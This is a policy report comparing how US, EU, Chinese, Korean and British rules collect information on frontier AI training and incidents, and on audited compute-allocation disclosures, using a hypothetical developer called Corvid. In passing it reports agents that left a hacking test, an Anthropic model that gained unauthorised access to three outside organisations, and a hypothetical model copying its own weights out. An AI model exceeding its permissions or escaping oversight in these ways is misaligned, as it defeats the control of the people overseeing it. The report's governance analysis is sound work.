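Under the text before the US House of Representatives, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it would have to renew every year. The statement would cover the company's names and offices, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners include everyone who has held at least 5% at any time in the past five years. The government would publish a list of the companies that had filed. A company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, which is small next to the $1 billion in spending that makes a developer "large".

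The register would contain nothing about compute. A developer that newly qualifies also gets 90 days to file, or longer in the law's first year. If Corvid first qualified by starting its run, its statement would be due around the time the run ended and would contain no mention of the run.

The incident rules are broader than California's. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to its weights. The Hugging Face hack would very likely have qualified, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Those 72 hours would still have started after Hugging Face had found the intruders.

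One official would run nearly all of this, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The Under Secretary would:

- write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- receive the registrations, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries
- license the outside organisations that assess the very largest developers, and revoke their licences
- receive those organisations' assessments at least every six months
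- review disputed redactions in the published versions
- raise the thresholds that decide who is covered

The power to sue would remain with the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend a model after consulting the Under Secretary, even if the Under Secretary disagreed.

This arrangement has a good practical argument behind it, because someone who reads every incident report and every assessment may notice that two companies have had the same failure, which neither company could see alone. But the bill sets detailed rules to keep the outside assessors independent of the AI industry and has no similar rules for the official who licenses them. If a company won that official over, it would gain influence over the rules, the assessors and how its own reports are read.

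The bill exempts assessments by licensed organisations, and the material behind them, from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The exemption does not mention registrations, incident reports or the quarterly summaries. The bill limits access to the reports and summaries to staff who need them, but if a journalist requested an incident report, the department would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions to withhold it, such as the one for confidential business information. Each state's own records law would cover copies sent to its attorney general. California expressly exempts its incident reports, so developers could have weaker protection under the federal system than they have now.

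The FRONTIER Act could end the state reporting systems altogether. It would stop states from enforcing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The ban also covers disclosures to a state about a model's training, where they relate to catastrophic risk. States therefore probably could not demand compute figures for that purpose, and the federal register would not collect them either. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute threshold without regular filings showing how much compute developers were using.

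### Reports that a regulator may not use

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, June 2026), drafted by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate the models and developers it covers, using capability thresholds or other measures. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events, or less if the Secretary shortened the deadline.

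Some of these are incidents, such as a model trying to escape human oversight or someone stealing its weights. Others are capabilities. A developer would have to report a model that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important infrastructure or with weapons of mass destruction, or one that had shown, unprompted, that it could speed up AI research in ways that threaten national security or public safety. A company might discover any of these soon after training, so Commerce could learn of a dangerous model before its release without having known about the training run. Near misses count too, if only luck or an outsider prevented the harm.

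The bill excludes behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to bring it out, if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would do the same in public use. OpenAI's agents were told to hack, but not to leave the test, so the exclusion probably would not have covered their behaviour.

In return, the developer's reports are exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and no one may use them as evidence against the developer in court. No government may use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the duty to report. Commerce can share reports with other agencies, including intelligence agencies, but the same restrictions apply to those agencies. A prosecutor who finds the same facts independently can still use them.

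This protection removes the fear that would make a company's lawyers shorten a report to New York's DIGIT. But an exception lets agencies use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose Corvid reports that its model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, and Commerce orders the company to disconnect the model. Commerce would call the order risk prevention, but Corvid would call it regulation. If courts read the exception broadly, companies would have little protection, while a narrow reading could leave the government aware of a danger but unable to act until it had proved the danger again from other evidence.

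Under the bill, a developer that failed to file a report could owe up to $2 million a day. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill does not require any public reports.

### The unpublished framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different kind of reporting. According to De Mooy, it directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to the models themselves for up to 30 days before release. No form is known to go with this access. Participation is voluntary, although De Mooy suspects that companies comply because refusing would be worse for them. That summer, the government used an export-control order to keep Anthropic's frontier models offline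 for 19 days.

Semafor reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish it. A developer outside those talks cannot look up which models the framework covers. The administration has also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

The best case for this secrecy, from Semafor's commentary, is that early access gives the government a head start on new hacking capabilities and on defences against them. That is a reason to keep the test results secret, but a much weaker reason to hide which models need testing. De Mooy observes that export controls have long combined published technical thresholds with classified assessments. Like Pistillo and colleagues, she would accept a compute threshold as a first screen. She would also have the government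 publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

Even a published version would come too late to give notice of training, because the 30 days begin when a model is nearly ready for release.

| Regime | Who files, and with whom | What, and when | Who else may see it | What becomes public | Compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule (revoked January 2025) | Developers planning runs, and owners of clusters, above the thresholds; Commerce Department | Planned runs and clusters each quarter; answers to questions within 30 days | Confidential at the company's request | Nothing confidential, unless the president decided otherwise | Yes for clusters; for runs, at least that they exceed the threshold |
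| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers; Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; from large developers, risk summaries about every three months | For incidents: Attorney General, Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Companies' frameworks and transparency reports; anonymised yearly summary goes to Legislature and governor | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; DIGIT | Incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, registration at least every two years and quarterly risk summaries | Other government authorities | Companies' frameworks and transparency reports; yearly report by DIGIT | No |
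| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent audits | – | Safety frameworks | None among the reported duties |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee, September 2026) | Frontier developers; Under Secretary of Commerce | Incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, yearly registration and audit, and quarterly risk summaries | US Attorney General for audits; state attorneys general who opt in | List of registered developers; frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits | No |
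| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Developers that the Secretary designates; Secretary of Commerce | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities within 7 days | Other agencies; congressional leaders are told of the gravest cases | Nothing required | No, though the Secretary could add it |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers that take part; group led by the National Security Agency | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | Not disclosed | Nothing required | Not disclosed |

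## What the European Union and Asian governments collect

EU law requires Corvid to report its March training run if it plans to sell the model in Europe, and the notice can be due before the run begins. No American law in force requires Corvid to report the run. China and South Korea also collect filings, but China's cover services offered to the public and South Korea's cover how a developer manages risk.

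### One model through the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the text current to 27 July 2026, requires Corvid to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold, and to include the information needed to show that it will. In practice that means a compute estimate and the assumptions behind it. The article does not require Corvid to say where the cluster is or when the run will end. If Corvid used the chip method, its arithmetic would reveal the number of chips and the length of the run, which a testing institute could use to plan its work. The design method would reveal little about the timetable.

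The duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines this broadly to include offering the model through a cloud service, and using it in-house for work that is essential to a product for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. The duties probably wouldn't cover a model that Corvid kept in its own laboratory to help design the next one. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed has a similar but wider gap.

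Corvid can contest the classification by arguing, with its notice, that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite the compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The burden of proof is on Corvid. That burden is harder to meet before training, when a company has no finished model to test and has to argue from forecasts or from smaller models of the same design.

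Contesting does not delay Corvid's extra duties either. They apply from the day the model met the threshold, and if the Commission accepts the argument, they end on the day it notifies Corvid. A developer that did nothing while waiting for the decision would already be in breach if the Commission rejected its argument.

The Commission may also designate a model without a notice if it learns that the developer should have reported it. It may do the same for a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model is designated in this second way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Act already contains general criteria for such decisions, but more detailed ones may take a while. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU Commission sets out priorities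 for AI Act implementation*, that an internal Commission document listed them among the tasks to de-prioritise in 2026.

### The file that stays with the developer

Corvid has to give the Commission most of the information the EU makes it record only on request. It must keep a technical file on the model and provide it when asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The file describes the model's architecture, how Corvid trained and tested it and on what data, and the computing resources and energy used. Annex XI of the Act, which lists the contents, requires the training time and gives the number of floating-point operations as an example of a compute figure.

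Corvid has to keep the file up to date for as long as the model is in use. Developers of smaller open models can be exempt from keeping one, but the exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. National authorities that need something from the file must ask the AI Office to request it. Companies that build products on the model get a separate, less detailed set of documents.

The notices give the EU a register of large models in the narrow sense, while developers keep much fuller records in their own offices. This helps security, because a spy who broke into the AI Office would find only the files the office had already requested. It is less useful for statistics, because no one can total the compute used by different developers without first collecting their files.

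The energy figures would be hard to add up in any case. If a developer does not know how much energy a model took, Annex XI lets it estimate the amount from the compute, but developers can do this in several ways. Suppose each of Corvid's 100,000 chips draws 0.7 kilowatts. Over 90 days the chips use about 151 gigawatt-hours. If Corvid also counted the servers, the network and the cooling, the draw might be 1.2 kilowatts per chip and the total 259 gigawatt-hours. A common method would settle which figure to report, but the document that Bertuzzi saw de-prioritised that method too. (The EU collects energy data on whole data centres separately.)

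Article 78 of the Act governs who may see this information. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security. They may request only data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement is in place.

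Article 78 restricts the disclosure of information much more than its use. It does not stop the AI Office from finding a breach in Corvid's file and fining Corvid for it, so a European developer's lawyers have the same reason as those in New York to keep an account short. The AI Incident Reporting Act proposed in Congress, by contrast, would bar most enforcement based on a developer's own report.

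### A list that is hard to find

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of such a list on the Commission's website. The article sets no deadline for the first list, so the Commission may not strictly be late, but the first notifications were due in August 2025.

Even a complete list might contain little. The Act requires a list of models but does not specify what information it should include about each one. It also requires the Commission to respect trade secrets, which is awkward when a model has not yet been announced. Suppose Corvid notifies the Commission in March of a model that it will announce in the autumn. If the Commission listed the model in April, rivals would learn that Corvid was training a large model. The Commission could reasonably withhold the entry until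 release. The public would lose very little, and customers could still check whether a model on sale had gone through the procedure.

For now, the public instead sees the summaries of training content that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. Shortly after enforcement began, researchers had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models lacked one, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The count of 20 leaves out older models, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. The summaries cover data and copyright, so they can't replace a list of the most powerful models. But the researchers had to work out for themselves which models needed a summary, and a published list would identify some of those models.

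### The AI Office at work

Corvid sends its notice, its technical file and any report of a serious incident to the AI Office. The office compares them with other developers' submissions, tests models, orders corrections and issues fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Because it both collects the information and regulates developers, it can act on an alarming file without asking another agency, as New York's DIGIT can.

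Developers had to notify the office from August 2025, but it could not fine them until 2 August 2026. During that first year it held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from developers and pressed them to improve how they assess risk. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these dialogues remain the office's "first tool of choice" and that its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers extend to asking a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

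The office used the first of these powers within the month. It sent formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of letters. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training content and had not taken part in the dialogues.

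The reports disagree about which companies received which letter. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, says that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, were asked about safety. Mondaq's version is more detailed and fits better with what AIAL had found, so the larger group probably received the questions about copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients. In October it was still reviewing the replies, and a request does not in itself mean that it has found a company broke the law.

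It is also unclear how binding the letters were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems (finished products, as distinct from the models inside them), a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq. These letters, however, went to developers of models, and Article 91 lets the Commission require documents from those developers. The Act's article on fines for them also covers failure to comply with a request. On that reading, ignoring the letters would have been risky despite their title, though a company might still have contested the point.

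The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One request concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerned an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had already given the office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient. In California, the state agency had concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. The practical advantage of a general power to request information over a fixed list of reportable events is that the AI Office could ask questions without first deciding whether an incident met a reporting threshold.

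Bot Mutiny also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the agents were still being tested, while the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A court may have to decide, and a narrow ruling would weaken both the early notice and the incident rules, because both depend on the Act applying to models before their release.

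Documents also have limits as evidence. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly define what compliance and safety mean. They decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that relays reporting from the technology publisher Heise.

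Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's threshold is lower than the American one, so those 40 people will have more models to follow than the 30 or so that Epoch AI projected would exceed the American threshold. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps them. Anthropic offered that agency access to its Mythos model, an example of the information that the EU still receives only because companies volunteer it.

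The office also needs a way to find developers that never file. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels it has opened for outside reports. The public complaints tool does not take complaints about the duties of model developers. A second channel lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer, but they would rarely know about a run in progress. The third, a whistleblower tool, lets engineers and contractors send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. If Corvid hid its run, the AI Office's most likely way of learning about it would be a message from someone on the training team.

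### China's filings

China has the longest public lists, which record filings for AI services offered to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in China. If such a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Companies apply through the regulator's provincial offices. A company that only connects its product to a model someone else has filed completes a simpler registration with the provincial office.

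The assessment mostly covers content, and reviewers learn a good deal from it about what the service will refuse to say. A national technical standard specifies how companies should screen their training data and has them test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering risks that range from political subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy.

The regulator publishes lists of hundreds of services, with the name of the model or service, the company, the province and the filing date, but not the training compute. Anyone in China can use the lists to check whether a chatbot has been through the procedure. This is close to the public check that McKernon and colleagues wanted, and more than the EU has so far offered for its most powerful models.

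But the lists don't show who is training what. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If Corvid had a Chinese rival that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a model for its own engineers, the rival would not have to file, while a small company with a modest chatbot would have to file before launch. Size has little effect on who must file, so the number of entries is a better guide to how many companies are selling AI services than to how close any of them is to the frontier.

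### South Korea's reports on risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a compute threshold. A developer whose system passes it must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local agent, who can file for them.

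Corvid's model would be well above the threshold. The company's report would describe what it had done about the risks, so it would be more like the summaries California collects than the EU's notice. The Act does not require Corvid to announce a run before it starts. Officials could infer from the filing that the model had used more than 10^26 operations, but the duty to submit results does not itself require Corvid to report the exact total.

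The penalties are light. A company that failed to submit its results would first face an investigation and an order to comply, and would be fined only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is less than the cost of running Corvid's cluster for an hour. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a large developer complies, it will be because it wants to do business in South Korea and stay on good terms with the ministry.

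### Britain's institute and the borrowed models

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has the specialists a registry would need to interpret developers' filings, but it has no statutory right to filings or models. Developers give it early access to models under voluntary agreements.

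The weakness of that position became clear in September 2026. The institute disclosed that it had not seen Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then reported that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI either. The White House had asked both companies to withhold their models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

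The Trump administration soon reversed the block, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

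A statute would have helped up to a point. The White House had made a request, and a legal duty to the British government would have given a company a respectable reason to decline it. But no British law could have obliged an American company to break a formal export-control order, like the one that kept Anthropic's models offline that summer. A duty to report compute or the dates of a run would be easier to defend than a duty to hand over a model, because it would reveal far less. Britain could also apply the duty to companies that sell in its market, as the EU does, but its market is smaller, so the threat of exclusion would be less effective.

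The institute's case also shows that filings and expertise are useful in different ways. In September its staff knew how to test a frontier model but had no right to demand one, whereas the AI Office has that right but is still building its testing facility.

Of these systems, only the EU's calls for a notice tied to the training of a particular model. China's is the only one known to include a public register.

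| Jurisdiction | What triggers a filing | Who receives it | What the developer hands over | What the public can see | Compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A model meets the compute threshold, or it becomes known that it will | AI Office | Notice within two weeks; technical file on request; reports of serious incidents | Summaries of training content; the Act also requires a list of models with systemic risk | Yes, in the notice and the file |
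| China | A public generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Cyberspace Administration, through provincial offices | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Names of services and companies, with province and date | None in the published lists |
| South Korea | A system passes the compute threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | Results of risk management | No duty to publish the results | Only as the trigger |
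| United Kingdom | Nothing; developers take part by agreement | AI Security Institute | Early access to models | Whatever the institute chooses to publish | No duty to give one |

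## Reporting how all computing power is used, and checking it

A notice about a training run, even one as early as the EU's, covers a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Suppose Corvid finishes its run in May and starts no other that year. It then uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for experiments, each far below every legal threshold, and another 20,000 to run AI agents that write and test training code. A register of training runs would include none of this work. Yet at the same useful speed as before, those 60,000 chips perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than half the total for the March run.

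The gap matters most to people who want to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if a government delayed training runs and left research alone, better algorithms would pile up unused, which he calls a software overhang. Progress could jump once the government approved the next run, and in the meantime China could steal the unused methods.

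Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A register with start dates could have confirmed the delay. But only a report on all of Anthropic's computing power would show whether the company used its chips during those weeks for security work, for serving customers, or for experiments that would make the delayed model stronger.

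Limits on internal use are also hard to check. The legislative outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Lifland, an inspector checking this wait has to know that none of the company's internal workloads runs the new model. The inspector also has to know that the company isn't getting the same research done through the model's public version or a rival's model.

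A government that doesn't plan to slow AI development could still use the reports to avoid mistaking a smaller final training run, like GPT-5's, for a sign that research had slowed.

### Logging the work

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, calls its audited compute-use report a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company would produce one.

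The company first logs every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips, in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so Corvid's 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. Because GPU-hours measure time rather than arithmetic, the company can log them without estimating utilisation, the least certain number in the chip method of counting FLOP. But comparing the result with a threshold of 10^26 operations still requires that estimate.

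Each entry gives the chip type, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets. For inference (running a trained model), it records which model ran and how many tokens it processed. It keeps the transcript unless it has agreed with the customer to store nothing, and it notes whether the exchange is later used in training. The same rules apply when staff use models in-house. Monitoring jobs, in which one model checks another's traffic, get their own entries, each with a pointer to the monitored workload.

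Pointers matter even more for research by AI agents. If an engineer asks an agent to try ten versions of a training method, the conversation uses few GPU-hours, but the ten jobs the agent launches may use thousands. Dean and Larsen propose that each research entry list the agent that started the job and any workloads and agents that the job started. An auditor could then trace a large experiment back to the engineer's request.

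### Turning the log into percentages

The company next converts its different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion can greatly change the result. Suppose Corvid buys 20,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, and uses them all for research while its 100,000 old H100s serve customers. Research then takes 17% of the total by number of chips, but 33% in H100-equivalents. No single ratio suits every job, because one chip may beat another by more at running models than at training them. Companies would therefore have to publish the ratios they used.

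The company then sorts the work, partly by hand and partly with AI. It mainly has to decide whether each job counts as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen define as compute with any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also improves safety. This typically includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference that supports these.

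Finally, the company estimates how much of its capacity was idle. Idle chips include spares kept ready to replace broken ones, chips in machines that are down, and chips in new racks that haven't been switched on yet. Without this estimate, the shares would not add up to the whole fleet, and an auditor could not tell an idle chip from one whose work was not logged.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, compares the company with a second version of it that has moved most of its research capacity elsewhere. The last column applies the change to Corvid's 100,000 chips.

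| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation | Change for Corvid, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | −45,000 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | −1,000 |
| **Capabilities total** | **66%** | **20%** | **−46,000** |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% | +32,000 |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that look for misuse) | 4% | 11% | +7,000 |
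| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | +7,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The headline figure of 66% is the 64% for research plus the 2% of computing power that served customers but also produced training material. The blog's caption includes that 2% in the 19% for customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate. The 1% in the second version is the remainder that brings those shares to 100% and the capabilities total to 20%. Internal inference, such as coding agents for staff, has no separate row because the company assigns it to capabilities or non-capabilities research by purpose.

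Reducing capabilities work from 66% to 20% of computing power would cut it by 70%. About two-thirds of the freed chips would go to customers, so the company would have more to sell, if there were buyers. Non-capabilities research, which includes safety research, would nearly triple. Progress would probably slow by less than 70%, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

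A limit set as a share of computing power is also weak if the company keeps buying chips. If Corvid's fleet grew from 100,000 to 330,000 chips, 20% of it would be 66,000 chips, as many as the company used for capabilities work before the cut. Anyone reading the percentages would also need the total number of chips.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating pace. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published the scheme quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

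### Where capabilities work ends

The accuracy of the 66% figure depends on how capabilities work is separated from everything else. Some of Corvid's work is easy to place. A classifier that detects requests for nerve-agent recipes is a safeguard, and building a bigger model is capabilities work. Kolt and colleagues could not place methods that make a model better at following instructions in their own scheme for sharing information. Such methods count as capabilities work here because any positive effect on capabilities is enough.

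Testing is harder to classify. Suppose Corvid gives the same difficult hacking test to 40 partly trained versions of a model. This is safety work if Corvid wants to know when the model becomes dangerous, and capabilities work if it wants to pick the best training recipe. The code, data and GPU-hours are identical in both cases, so the log would not show which it was, and one run of the test could easily serve both purposes.

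In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, and should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their activities. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that the simplest definition to meet all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a definition with exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development, because it leaves companies room for safety research and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would consider dropping the exceptions if these caused too many disputes.

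In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. That rule is sensible for a report that only informs the public, but under a cap it can discourage safety research. Imagine that Corvid may use 20% of its compute for capabilities and uses 11% for safety research, and that a cautious auditor classes half of the safety research as capabilities. Corvid would then have to fit 5.5 percentage points of safety research into its 20%, and the easiest way to make room would be to do less of it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers can game figures they compile themselves, and want accounting rules that leave less room for this without discouraging work to reduce risks. Over-counting leaves less room for gaming, but at the expense of that work.

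Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a report on compute, but an engineer can come up with a clever idea for training in an afternoon without using any GPU-hours. The report would include that idea only when someone tested it at scale.

### Publishing and auditing

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the allocation perhaps every two weeks. A report would include the shares and conversion ratios, an explanation of the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

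The sample would catch large misclassified projects much more reliably than small ones. If a capabilities project used 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including it (1 − 0.9^30). If it used 1%, the chance would fall to 26% for one report, although a project that continued all year would almost certainly appear in at least one of the year's 26 reports. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was misclassified.

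Dean and Larsen would put the disclosure first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with more serious liability, such as financial filings. The enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said in October that the agency would act when companies' AI disclosures fell short, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026), but he was talking about what investors need to know. A company could argue that investors don't care whether three percentage points of compute went to safety or capabilities research, and a privately held developer may not have to file at all.

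The last step is for an outside auditor to verify the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. An auditor with full access to Corvid's log could confirm the first and still miss a second cluster in another country.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do the first task without revealing a company's secrets to the verifier. In its design, devices on the network cables record evidence of what ran on the chips. The company keeps this evidence and gives the verifier only signed hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the data. Later the verifier picks a random part of the evidence, and the company must load it into a secure environment that both sides trust to produce a report in an agreed format and reveal nothing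 else. If the company had edited the evidence after sending the hashes, the two would no longer match.

Sources disagree about how close such tools are to use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training would for now probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, and he is describing a harder problem than a national registry faces, because rival states each expect the other to cheat. A national auditor can interview engineers, demand invoices and rely on the courts to punish lies, so it could start with ordinary logs and add the hardware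 later.

Qualified auditors may be scarcer than hardware. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California's SB 813 provides for the state to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. That investigation covered one incident, while a VCAD auditor would have to check 26 reports a year for each developer.

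Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors who added further measures to the basic procedure could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company was under strong pressure to mislead them. They base this estimate on argument, not on a trial audit. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, Corvid could report using 20% for capabilities when it actually used 26%. The extra 6,000 chips would perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than seven times the EU's threshold and about three-quarters of the American one. A developer with a million such chips could hide a run of 7.6 × 10^26 operations within the same margin.

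An audit that accurate could show that a company had cut capabilities work from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it could not rule out a secret frontier run.

### Confidential filings on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a narrower requirement in its blueprint, under which developers would report how far AI has automated AI research. Most of these disclosures would go to the government in confidence. They are modeled on American financial reporting, in which companies file every quarter and promptly after major events. A developer would have four business days after discovering a material change in automation to report it.

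The main figure in each filing would be the share of compute used for autonomous work by AI agents in each of four categories of research activity. Developers could supplement this with their own estimates, such as how many hours a human researcher would have needed. They would also report how much of the agents' output a person had checked, and whether supervisors had the time, information and ability to intervene before the output went into further research.

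ARI's filings and VCAD would show different changes. Suppose Corvid uses 64,000 chips for capabilities research in both spring and summer, but the share that agents run on their own grows from 10% (6,400 chips) to 40% (25,600 chips). A VCAD headline would be the same in both seasons, while ARI's scheme would probably require a filing within days. If Corvid's staff instead doubled the chips used in a training effort that people directed throughout, VCAD would show the increase, and the autonomous share might fall.

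The same log could supply both reports, since its pointers show which jobs an agent started. Someone would still have to decide whether a huge training run counts as autonomous just because an agent started it. ARI leaves measurement rules like this to the regulator.

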